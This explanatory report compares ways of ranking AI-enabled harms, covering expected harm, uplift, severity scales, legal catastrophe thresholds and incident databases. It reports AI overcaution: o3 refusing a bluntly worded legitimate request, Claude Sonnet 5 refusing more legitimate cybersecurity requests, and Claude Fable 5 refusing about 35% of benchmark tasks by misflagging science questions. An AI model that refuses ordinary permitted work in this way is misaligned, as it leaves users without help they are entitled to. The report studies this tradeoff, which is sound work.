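# Estimating the relative severity of different kinds of AI-enabled harm

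## What a developer has to compare, and why

Companies that build large AI models train them to refuse requests that could lead to harm, or to answer them safely. These harms are very different from one another. A model might help a scammer write to pensioners, encourage someone who is thinking of suicide, find a vulnerability in a hospital's network, or advise someone who wants to start an epidemic. Efforts to prevent these harms all draw on the same staff, computing time and patience of ordinary users, so every developer ranks the harms, even if only implicitly. Estimating their relative severity means basing that ranking on evidence.

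A team usually has a few months before release and must decide which harm categories to work on in the next month. A harm category is a class of harm that the team estimates and tests as one unit. The team can add only a limited number of training examples and has limited hours for red-teaming, in which people attack the model on purpose to find its failures. It must also limit over-refusal, which occurs when the model declines legitimate requests because they resemble harmful ones. The team has a table of test results that lists a failure rate for each category, meaning the share of harmful test requests that the model fulfils.

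A real table of this sort appears in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety documentation for an August update to ChatGPT. OpenAI reports the share of safe responses. Turned round into failure rates, the figures for the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and for its predecessor in ChatGPT are these:

| Harm category | Predecessor (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Gore | 17.3% | 23.5% |
| Extremism | 5.7% | 9.4% |
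| Sexual content | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 6.1% | 7.8% |
| Self-harm | 6.3% | 6.6% |
| Violent crime | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| Hate | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Nonviolent crime | 1.3% | 0.3% |

OpenAI has released stronger models since, but reading such a table still poses the same problem. A developer who worked down it from the top would spend the month on gore, where the model fails almost eighty times as often as on nonviolent crime. That would be an odd choice, partly because gore seems the milder harm.

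Every failure in the table counts as one, however bad it is. Even within a single row, yes-or-no scoring can hide how severe the outcomes are. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), a study of AI agents that use software tools, reports that a filter on the agent's tools reduced the attack success rate (the failure rate under adversarial requests) to zero, but that one episode, 2% of the total, still reached level 4 on a graded severity scale through another channel.

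The rows are not comparable with each other either. OpenAI built its tests from cases that its existing models were handling badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The 9.4% for extremism and 6.6% for self-harm are therefore failure rates on two different sets of hard cases, and the difficulty of each set depends partly on who collected it. Some of the differences between the two models may also be noise. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference on extremism, although the failure rate rose by more than half. Even a significant change may not appear in real use. In long simulated conversations with adversarial users, the share of messages that broke the self-harm policy rose from 3.3% to 9.9%, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model online.

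The tests also leave out how many people make such requests, whether they could get the same help elsewhere, and what other safeguards would catch. OpenAI tests the model without the product's other safeguards, such as a filter that blocks graphic sexual content. Biological weapons and cyberattacks have no row of their own. OpenAI assesses them under its Preparedness Framework, which grades a model's capabilities, and it treats GPT-5.6 Sol as "High" in both areas. Nobody can compare a grade of "High" with a failure rate of 23.5% to decide which problem should get the month of work.

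### The terms

Severity is how bad a harm is if it happens. Likelihood is the chance that it happens in a stated period or, for common harms, how often it does. Expected harm combines the two by multiplying each possible outcome's probability by its severity and adding up the results.

expected harm = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃ + …, usually per year

For deliberate attacks, it helps to break the likelihood down further. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 criminal groups each attempt five ransomware attacks a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs its victim $1 million. Then 20 attacks succeed each year, and the expected annual harm is $20 million.

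If none of the groups uses the AI system, that $20 million is the baseline risk, meaning the expected harm without the system. Suppose a developer then releases the system with no safeguards and the success rate climbs to 3%, which raises the expected harm to $30 million a year. Uplift is how much access to the system adds to what people could do by other means. Here it is one percentage point, which costs victims an extra $10 million a year. The developer then adds safety training, and the success rate falls to 2.4%, leaving $24 million a year in residual harm. Refusals can't prevent $20 million of that, because the attackers could do that much damage without the model, so the developer can still work on reducing only the other $4 million.

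The baseline, which is what people could do by other means such as search engines, textbooks and rival models, changes over time. A capable model that anyone can download raises it for every other developer and so reduces the uplift from their own systems, though the harm itself is just as bad.

To compare categories, the team needs a severity weight for each one as well as a failure rate. The weight sets how much one failure in that category counts relative to one failure in another. Most of the difficulty is in finding these weights.

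### Three questions that people run together

A developer has to compare how bad each kind of harm is, how much the model adds to it, and how much further training would reduce it. A category can rank first on one of these measures and last on another. The figures below are again invented, and they assume that someone has already converted all three harms into dollars, which is itself contested.

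| | Damage from one event | Expected yearly harm without the model | Expected yearly harm with the model as now trained | Added by the model | Removed by another month of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | $5,000 | $40m | $42m | $2m | $0.5m |
| Ransomware | $1m | $20m | $24m | $4m | $0.2m |
| Engineered epidemic | $100bn | $10m | $13m | $3m | $0.1m |

The epidemic is by far the worst event. The model adds most to the harm from ransomware. The month would achieve most if spent on fraud, perhaps because the remaining fraud failures are simple and a few thousand examples would fix them, whereas the remaining ransomware failures look just like ordinary security work. These findings are compatible, and many disagreements about safety priorities are probably between people who are each right about a different column.

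The epidemic row also shows that a small change in one estimate can reorder such a ranking. It assumes a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 without the model and 1.3 in 10,000 with it. If the second figure were 1.5 in 10,000, the model would add $5 million, more than it adds to ransomware. No record of past epidemics could confirm or refute a difference of two in a hundred thousand.

People often use evidence about one of these questions to answer another. Murray and colleagues point out that AI companies' safety frameworks mostly set thresholds for what a model can do. Capability is a source of risk, but a test of capability does not cover who would attack, whom they would target or how. Failure rates can be misread too. A high rate shows room for improvement, and a series of results gives some idea of how fast a developer can improve. On OpenAI's tests, failures on sexual content fell from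 16.4% for the original GPT-5.5 Instant to 1.1% after its May update, then stood at 8.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol in August. To estimate from these results what another month would achieve, a team would also have to know what work went into each change, and even then it would not know how much harm the change prevented.

### Safety training and what it costs

A model trained only to predict text will attempt almost any request. Safety training teaches it to decline harmful requests or answer them safely. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's method. Each safety-related prompt belongs to a category, and each category has a written specification of what the model may and may not produce. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, a model reads a prompt together with the specification and writes out its reasoning and an answer. Another model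 judges the answers and discards the unsafe ones. The developer trains on the rest with the specification removed from the prompt, so that the model learns to apply the rules without seeing them. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model answers prompts, other models score the answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. OpenAI multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, so a plainly unsafe answer scores zero and a safe but useless one scores low.

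A team that wants to do better in one category can sharpen its specification, write more prompts, do more red-teaming or make the scoring stricter. Much of this work has to be done separately for each category, because each needs its own rules, examples and graders. The experts are not interchangeable either, since a virologist's expertise doesn't help with finding new kinds of investment scam.

Over-refusal is the less visible problem. A model has only the user's text to go on, and people with harmless and harmful aims often write the same thing. Yuan and colleagues gave o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse harmful requests, two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic compound from a distance. o3 fully answered the one worded like an engineering exercise and flatly refused the blunter one. A stricter policy would block that answer, but it would also turn away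 people who run firework displays.

Other developers report the same tradeoff. On coding tests related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. For Claude Fable 5.1, which has greater hacking ability than its predecessor, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin and accepted that its classifiers, separate programs that screen for misuse, would continue to block some benign work. Safeguards can also block work well outside the category the developer had in mind. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that when evaluators ran the earlier Claude Fable 5 on a benchmark of long tasks, it refused about 35% of them because it flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology" and handed over to another model.

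Better training methods can make a model both safer and more helpful. Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training. The one trained to keep its output safe, rather than to sort users' requests into acceptable and unacceptable, was safer on ambiguous requests, about as safe on openly malicious ones, and more helpful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise reports a model that handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 did while refusing fewer harmless ones. But a team deciding what to do next month has to work with the methods it has. With those, a stricter policy on cyberattacks means refusing more harmless requests, and since users will tolerate only so many of these refusals, the team has less room to be strict about other harms.

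### What ISO and NIST advise

Risk managers in other fields have long had to divide limited effort between different kinds of danger, and two general, voluntary guides set out the usual advice. One is from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and the other is the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST is revising its framework, and ISO, which confirmed its 2018 text in 2023, now lists it for revision.

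NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, and advises organisations to set priorities by assessed risk and potential impact. It warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can waste scarce resources. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the framework's list of concrete tasks, tells organisations to document the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, then prioritise their responses by impact, likelihood and "available resources or methods". The companion playbook, NIST's *Manage*, describes the usual practice of giving more of an organisation's limited resources to the more serious risks. ISO's *Risk management* (2018) is less definite. It also tells analysts to consider likelihood and magnitude, but lets each organisation decide how to determine the level of a risk.

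Ranking harms by likelihood-weighted impact is sound advice, and it already rules out ranking them by failure rate alone. But it does not specify whether to rank the total expected harm with the model in use or only the harm the model adds. In the invented example, fraud has the highest total, $42 million, although the model adds less to fraud than to either of the other harms. NIST writes of the impacts of AI systems, which suggests that the added harm matters. However, it offers no procedure for subtracting the harm that would have happened anyway, and it concedes that baselines for comparing AI with human activity are difficult to systematise.

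A ranking of harms also does not determine how to divide effort among them. A team may know that ransomware outranks fraud without knowing whether to spend 55% or 95% of the month on it. ISO comes closest to addressing this. It tells organisations to choose a response by balancing its benefits against cost, effort and disadvantages, but does not specify how to strike that balance. It also notes that a response can introduce new risks. Over-refusal is a good example of such a risk.

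Both bodies leave the value judgements to the organisation. NIST states that its framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". ISO says the criteria should reflect the organisation's values, objectives and obligations and take account of stakeholders' views. This is awkward for a company whose failures mostly harm people outside it. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so the company's objectives, obligations and consultations determine how much weight harm to those people receives.

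This advice is hardest to apply to rare disasters. ISO accepts that highly uncertain events are hard to quantify, which it considers a particular problem when the consequences are severe, and recommends combining several techniques. NIST goes further and tells organisations to halt development and deployment where catastrophic risks are present until they can sufficiently manage them. This is a limit rather than a share of a budget, so a developer who accepts it has to decide which categories of harm to trade off against each other and which to make subject to the limit.

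Developers can draw on several kinds of evidence for these comparisons. Records of past incidents show how often the more common harms occur and how much damage they do. Where records are sparse, developers can use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities or quantities from experts. Uplift studies measure what a model adds by comparing people working with and without it. Scenario models combine this evidence into an expected harm per year, and methods from insurance help account for the tail, the rare and very large outcomes that can outweigh everything else. To estimate how far additional training would reduce a harm, a team has to begin with its own tests, run before and after a round of training.

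## Choosing harm categories and a common scale of severity

A team has to set the boundaries of each harm category before it can assign the category a severity weight. It also needs a scale that can measure both an emptied bank account and an epidemic. Either choice can change the ranking before anyone has looked at evidence about the harms.

### Drawing the categories

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database maintained at MIT, is the fullest list to start from. It collects risks from earlier frameworks (1,725 risks from 74 frameworks by the March 2026 version) and sorts most of them into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The earlier frameworks covered eight of the 24 subdomains on average, which is a good reason not to write such a list from memory. The repository provides harm categories but no estimates of likelihood or severity.

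It fits safety training awkwardly. Most of the rows in OpenAI's table of test results, such as gore, extremism, sexual content and hate, fall within a single subdomain, "exposure to toxic content". That subdomain runs from profanity to child sexual abuse material, and no single weight could suit both. The fraud subdomain also groups student plagiarism with blackmail and humiliating sexual imagery. Other subdomains, such as competition between AI developers or the energy that data centres use, cover problems that a model cannot prevent by refusing requests.

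Merging different threats into one category can raise the category's rank and hide which threat a safeguard would reduce. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks, including "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm". They acknowledge that this category covers both state programmes for autonomous weapons and lone actors misusing off-the-shelf tools, and explain that a finer division would have overburdened the experts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that state programmes have a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years and lone actors independently have a 5% chance. The merged category then has a chance of 1 − (0.85 × 0.95), or about 19%. A developer might respond to that figure by putting most of its effort into refusing weapons requests. But states can build or buy their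 own models, so the refusals would mainly reduce the risk from lone actors.

Splitting a category has the opposite effect. In the previous section's invented example, fraud caused $42 million of expected harm a year, ransomware $24 million and engineered epidemics $13 million. If the team splits fraud into investment scams, romance scams and impersonation, at $14 million each, ransomware moves to the top of the list although the amount of harm is the same. This matters if the team works down the ranking, because it would then address ransomware before fraud. It also matters if the team gives every category an equal share or reports a simple average of failure rates, because fraud then counts three times instead of once. It makes no difference if the team funds whichever work removes the most harm per hour.

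Overlapping categories cause double counting. Saeri and colleagues' supplement describes the 24 subdomains as designed to be mutually exclusive, but Slattery and colleagues state that the domains are not. The subdomain "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" overlaps with the one on weapons, and Saeri and colleagues accept that an AI system that helps make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both. Adding up the expected harm of the two would count some epidemics twice.

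A reasonable rule is to put each outcome in exactly one category, and to split a category when its members differ greatly in severity, in who causes them, or in what training would fix them. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, do this for cyberattacks by distinguishing five tiers of attacker, from unskilled people who attack in volume to state operators, and modeling the routes of attack separately. However, every new category needs its own tests and evidence, and there is rarely much evidence to divide.

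### Deaths, dollars and years of health

A count of deaths is the easiest measure to understand, and for an epidemic it captures most of what matters. But it gives no weight to fraud, leaked medical records or sexual images made without consent unless somebody dies.

Fraud and ransomware losses are already measured in dollars, but two dollar figures may count different things. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of the global cost of cybercrime, about $500 billion a year, that includes spending on defence but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. A dollar also matters more to some people than to others. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of a person's savings, a common simplification in economics, then losing $5,000 hurts a pensioner with $10,000 about 70 times as much as it hurts someone with $500,000.

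Governments use the value of a statistical life to put deaths and dollars on one scale. Economists estimate it from what people will pay to slightly reduce their own risk of dying, or what extra wages they demand to accept slightly more risk, so despite its name it isn't the price of a particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to lower their risk by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation uses that figure for analyses with a base year of 2024, and updates it for inflation and incomes. It values injuries as fractions of the same amount, from 0.3% for a minor injury to 59.3% for a critical one.

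This figure comes from small, everyday risks, so applying it to a disaster is a leap. Multiplying it by a million deaths gives $13.7 trillion, but that leaves out the effect on a society of losing so many people at once. The value also rises with income, so a developer that used a local figure in each country would give less weight to deaths in poor countries. Using one figure everywhere avoids that. Some people object to putting any price on life, and there may be harms that nobody should trade off. But a team that spends its month preventing fraud rather than self-harm has already traded one harm against another, and a stated price lets other people see and dispute that choice.

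Health economists have a better unit for injury and illness, the disability-adjusted life year. One disability-adjusted life year is a year of healthy life lost, whether to early death or to living with an illness. A year of illness counts as a fraction of a year lost, and that fraction is called a disability weight. For the Global Burden of Disease study, Salomon and colleagues (2015) put the weight of severe depression at 0.658. A death at 20 that takes away 65 years of life therefore counts about as much as a year of severe depression for 100 people. That comparison is useful for a developer worried about how a chatbot affects vulnerable users, and counting deaths or dollars would not provide it directly.

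The weights come from surveys of ordinary people. In an earlier round, Salomon and colleagues (2012) showed about 30,000 respondents descriptions of two people and mostly asked which was healthier. Answers from a web survey and from four of the five countries with household or telephone surveys correlated at 0.9 or more with the pooled results, while those from the fifth, Bangladesh, correlated at 0.75. But these units measure only health, so a stolen pension counts only through the distress it causes, and a rigged election hardly counts at all.

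### The five-level rubric

Many researchers use a rubric instead of a common unit. A rubric is a table that describes each severity level separately for each kind of harm. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends such graded scales and points to those of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Saeri and colleagues adapted CSET's framework for their 272 experts. Their rubric covers ten areas of harm, three of which appear below. The last column is a conversion at $13.7 million per death that treats every casualty as a death.

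| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Physical harm in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities | – |
| 2 Minor | Up to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000–$1m | Election interference | – |
| 3 Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1m–$100m | Systematic voter suppression | $14m–$1.4bn |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100m–$10bn | Authoritarian takeover | $1.4bn–$13.7tn |
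| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100bn–$10tn+ | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in | Over $13.7tn |

The researchers acknowledge the rubric's faults, including a gap between levels 4 and 5. A loss of $50 billion has no level, because level 4 stops at $10 billion and level 5 starts at $100 billion. Level 5 originally started at $10 billion, but people who tried out the rubric found this too low, and some AI-related risks already cost more than that every year. The researchers raised the threshold and left the gap because they thought a sixth level would burden the experts for little gain in precision.

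They also doubt that the descriptions at each level are equally severe. The scale puts permanent authoritarian rule at the same level as one million deaths, and they suggest that it might belong nearer 100 million. They write that settling this would take a separate expert study of the scale itself.

The conversion in the last column shows a wider mismatch. At the US value, $100 billion corresponds to about 7,300 deaths, a death toll that the rubric places at level 4. A risk can therefore be rated "catastrophic" for financial losses that are less than a hundredth as severe as the deaths needed for the same rating. The researchers note that experts may have concentrated on the kind of harm that was easiest to quantify, so two experts who gave a risk the same rating may have had very different disasters in mind.

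The ten areas don't include psychological harm, which is much of what a team working on self-harm wants to prevent. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which rates real incidents on a similar rubric, has since added it. The tracker rates each incident separately, whereas the experts judged total harm over five years, so anyone who borrows a rating needs to know which of the two it describes. For example, a million frauds of $5,000 each over five years would together reach level 4, but each would be level 1 in the tracker.

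### What goes wrong when people average the levels

The rubric is an ordinal scale, meaning that its levels are ranked but not evenly spaced. The experts gave each risk a probability for every level. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a chart of the results, uses these probabilities to calculate an "expected severity", a weighted average of the levels from 1 to 5. This average treats the levels as if they were evenly spaced. The chart also plots the chance of level 3 or worse.

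Suppose Risk X is certain to cause level 3 harm, costing about $10 million. Risk Y has a 50% chance of causing level 1 harm, costing almost nothing, and a 50% chance of causing level 5 harm, costing $100 billion.

| | Average level | Chance of level 3 or worse | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk X | 3.0 | 100% | $10 million |
| Risk Y | 3.0 | 50% | $50 billion |

On the chart, the two risks would look equally severe and X would look more likely, but the expected loss from Y is 5,000 times as large.

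Averaging severity levels can greatly understate the expected financial loss, because each level of the financial column is roughly 100 times the one below. A typical loss at level L is about 10^(2L+1) dollars, which gives $100,000 at level 2, $10 million at level 3 and $1 billion at level 4. Averaging the levels therefore averages the logarithms of the losses, which gives too little weight to rare, very large losses. In MIT FutureTech's worked example, a risk has probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5% for the five levels, and an average level of 2.55, which corresponds to about $1.3 million. Converting each level to dollars before averaging gives an expected loss of about $5.2 billion, roughly 4,000 times as much.

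Real rankings have this problem too. In the experts' results, dangerous capabilities and competition between developers tie at 3.49, although the average probability of catastrophe is 21.5% for one and 16.6% for the other.

Converting levels to dollars before averaging is the right fix, but it makes the result depend heavily on the dollar value assigned to level 5. In MIT FutureTech's example, 97% of the $5.2 billion expected loss comes from the 5% chance of level 5. If a level 5 event costs $1 trillion rather than $100 billion, and the rubric allows for either, the expected loss rises almost tenfold. An average of levels at least avoids this dependence, and it shows where the middle of expert opinion lies. Saeri and colleagues also publish the full distributions, so readers can do the conversion with a level 5 value they are willing to defend.

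Many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid that combines a level of likelihood with a level of severity, and it has a similar problem. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Suppose a team scores each risk by multiplying its two levels. Its five likelihood levels are under 1% a year, 1–10%, 10–50%, 50–90% and over 90%, and its severity scale puts a $2 million loss at level 3 and a $9 billion loss at level 4. A 9% chance of losing $9 billion then scores 2 × 4 = 8, while a 60% chance of losing $2 million scores 4 × 3 = 12. The team would prioritise the second risk, even though its expected loss is $1.2 million and the first's is $810 million. Cox also found that matrices can do worse than random choice when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare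 ones severe. AI-enabled harms largely follow that pattern, ranging from everyday scams to rare but severe events such as engineered epidemics.

A matrix is easy to read, and a careful designer can avoid some of these errors. If each step on either axis multiplies likelihood or severity by the same factor, adding the two levels gives a rough logarithm of the expected loss, which ranks risks approximately correctly. This method works only for harms that have one typical size, and the harms people most want to rank are those that might be trivial or enormous.

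Other researchers rank harms by severity without trying to measure how much worse one is than another. *AI Harmonics* (2025) argues that annotators often disagree about severity, and that the differences in severity between psychological, financial and physical harm may not be meaningfully measurable. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, apply similar reasoning to 1,498 recorded incidents. They use extensions of the Gini index, best known as a measure of income inequality, to find how concentrated the severity ratings are for each kind of harm. Environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms score highest on this measure.

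Giudici and colleagues offer this only as a guide to which harms deserve a closer look, which is sensible because concentration doesn't measure the amount of harm. A team that has to divide a month of work between harms needs to know at least roughly how many times worse one is than another.

### Weights from panels, sentences and surveys

One way to get such ratios for harms that share no natural unit is multicriteria scoring, which people in other fields have used. *Drug Harms in the UK* (Nutt, King and Phillips, 2010) describes how a panel of specialists scored 20 drugs in a one-day workshop. The panel used 16 criteria, nine for harm to the user and seven for harm to others. On each criterion, they gave the most harmful drug 100 and scored the others in proportion. They then weighted the criteria by judging how much the gap between 0 and 100 on one criterion, such as deaths, mattered compared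 with the same gap on another, such as crime. Each drug's total is the weighted sum of its scores.

total harm = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₆s₁₆

Alcohol came first with 72 points out of 100, ahead of heroin with 55 and crack cocaine with 54. Critics, notably Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011), objected to basing policy on a single ranking of this kind. One problem is that alcohol scores highly because so many people drink it, so the total mixes the harm to each user with the number of users. The ranking itself was fairly stable, with similar results when van Amsterdam, Nutt and colleagues (2015) repeated the exercise with 40 experts from across the European Union.

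An AI developer could score its harm categories in the same way, and the team would have to write down its reasons. The team would need to score severity and frequency separately to avoid the problem with alcohol. The method also suits only harms within a few orders of magnitude of each other. In the earlier example, an engineered epidemic costs 20 million times as much as a single fraud. If the epidemic scores 100, the fraud should score 0.000005, but a panel asked for whole numbers would write 0 or 1.

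Criminologists have weighted crimes by the prison sentences they carry. *The Cambridge Crime Harm Index* (Sherman, Neyroud and Neyroud, 2016) weights each offence by the number of days in prison that English sentencing guidelines set as the starting point for a first offender. The starting point is 15 years (5,475 days) for murder and five years (1,825 days) for rape, so one murder counts as much as three rapes. Statistics Canada uses actual sentences, multiplying the share of offenders who go to prison by the average length of their sentences. Its first weights, in 2009, ranged from 7 for possessing cannabis to 7,042 for murder.

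These weights take little work to produce and have some democratic standing, since they come from public institutions rather than a company's staff. They could help a developer compare kinds of ordinary crime. The main objection is that sentences reflect blame and politics as well as harm. Canada's legalisation of cannabis possession for adults in 2018 did not end whatever harm the drug does to its users. Sentences also have an upper limit. A court can't imprison someone who kills a thousand people for a thousand times as long as someone who kills one, so the index is no use for disasters. Lawful harms, including many that a chatbot might cause by what it says to a lonely teenager, get no weight.

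A developer can also ask the public to rate severity. *The National Survey of Crime Severity* (Wolfgang, Figlio and colleagues, 1985) reports a 1977 survey in which about 60,000 Americans rated crimes in proportion to a bicycle theft. A fatal stabbing scored 35.7 and a bombing that killed 20 people scored 72.1. Taken literally, these scores mean that 20 deaths are about twice as bad as one. Few respondents would defend that if it were pointed out to them, and a developer who used such weights would neglect large disasters.

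Surveys are more informative about content that people encounter directly. *Understanding International Perceptions of the Severity of Harmful Content Online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,696 internet users in eight countries. In every country, perceived severity rose exponentially from the mildest content to the worst, which is another reason to distrust evenly spaced levels. But the countries differed significantly over which content was worse, so a company that applies one set of weights worldwide will contradict public opinion somewhere. People's reactions are good evidence of the severity of gore or hate speech, where distress and offence are a large part of the harm, but poor evidence of the severity of epidemics, which hardly any respondent could judge from experience.

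Since each method covers a different range, a team will probably need several, joined at a harm they have in common, most obviously death. If a murder corresponds to 5,475 days of prison and $13.7 million, then one day of sentence corresponds to about $2,500, and a rape to $4.6 million. If the same death, at age 20, takes away 65 years of healthy life, each year is worth about $210,000, and a year of severe depression about $139,000. Every step is subject to the errors of the method behind it, so the results are accurate to an order of magnitude at best. That can be enough to show that one category outweighs another a hundredfold, but if two categories are within a factor of three, the team would do better to treat them as tied.

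### How laws and companies define catastrophe

Laws and company policies already imply exchange rates between lives and money, because they define catastrophe in terms of both. The main example is California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI legislation, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident.

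New York's RAISE Act now uses the same thresholds as California's SB 53, fifty people and $1 billion. When the governor first signed the act in December 2025, it set the line at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, gives those earlier figures. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, quotes the new definition and reports that the governor signed the final text on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier draft of SB 53 also set the line at 100 people, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

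OpenAI sets a much higher threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Dividing the dollars by the number of people in each definition gives its implied exchange rate between economic damage and casualties.

| Definition | People | Money | Implied dollars per person |
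|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, and RAISE from January 2027 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1bn | $20m |
| RAISE as first signed | 100 killed or seriously injured | $1bn | $10m |
| OpenAI, "severe harm" | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions | Roughly $100m |
| Expert rubric, level 5 | More than 1 million killed | $100bn or more | $100,000 |

The implied values differ a thousandfold. The two legal values fall on either side of the US value of a statistical life, although they count serious injuries along with deaths. Probably nobody chose these ratios on purpose. The severity labels are inconsistent too. An incident that killed 60 people would be "catastrophic" under California law but only "substantial" on the experts' rubric.

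Other company policies give no figures to compare. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds of three developers. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, and Anthropic's policy at the time had no cyber threshold. Anterola and colleagues also warn against comparing SB 53's $1 billion directly with an estimate of expected harm, because the law's figure applies to one incident and expected harm is usually a yearly total.

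SB 53 is narrow in other ways that matter to someone setting weights. It covers only three kinds of risk: models giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, models carrying out cyberattacks or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and models evading control. A wave of scams that took $5,000 from each of a million people would cost $5 billion and still fall outside the definition, because it is not a single incident. A ransomware attack in which a human criminal directed the model throughout would apparently fall outside it too. The law also leaves out risks from information already publicly accessible elsewhere in similar form, which is a rough way of subtracting the baseline.

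A developer covered by the law has to publish how it assesses and mitigates these risks, however it ranks harms itself. But a legal threshold can't serve as a severity weight, because an incident that kills 51 people and one that kills 51 million both exceed it.

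## Using records of past incidents

Journalists, volunteers, police forces and AI developers all keep records of past incidents, but they count different things. A difference between two sources' totals may therefore only reflect a difference in how they count.

### What each source counts

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports, mostly from the news, about AI systems that caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a report, and editors group reports by event. One entry can cover a single death or a long episode with hundreds of victims and the lawsuits that followed.

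The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, automates this work. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models read summaries of AI-related news events, label each one an incident (an AI system led to actual harm), a hazard (it plausibly could have) or neither, and then merge events that look like duplicates. The monitor tracks incidents and hazards together, so anyone who wants to count only actual harm has to filter out the hazards.

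Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, pooled these two sources with AIAAIC, a third repository that also covers controversies. They removed OECD reports in which no harm had occurred and merged duplicates. That left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026, of which 6,129 came from the OECD.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds severity ratings to the AI Incident Database. People had rated only a fraction of the entries by hand. Only 214 incidents had labels from CSET's harm taxonomy when Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) wrote *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the automated method that replaced hand rating. A language model first summarises the reports, identifies the harms and assigns a risk category. In a separate step, it rates the severity of each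 harm from that structured summary rather than from the original reports, because commentary in the reports had led to misclassifications. The tracker now uses 13 harm categories with five levels each. Ten come from CSET's taxonomy, and MIT added psychological harm, epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation.

The tracker covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* Giudici and colleagues give a breakdown by type of risk for the 1,498 that it held on 10 June 2026:

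| Risk domain | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 567 | 38% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 314 | 21% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 243 | 16% |
| Misinformation | 196 | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 112 | 7% |
| Human-computer interaction | 42 | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 24 | 2% |

For direct financial harm, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents are rated at severity level 1 and only 10 at level 5. But level 1 also includes incidents with no reported financial harm, so most of the 1,166 probably have nothing to do with money. A team that wants to know how severe AI-enabled fraud is needs to remove those unrelated incidents before it looks at the distribution.

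The ratings also contain errors. After spot checks in 2025, Mylius estimated that about 20% of incidents had a rating one or two levels away from a human's. For financial harm, a one-level error can change the implied loss by a factor of 100. MIT now reports that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. That level of agreement may be low, since *AI Harmonics* notes that the database's curators often give the same incident different ratings.

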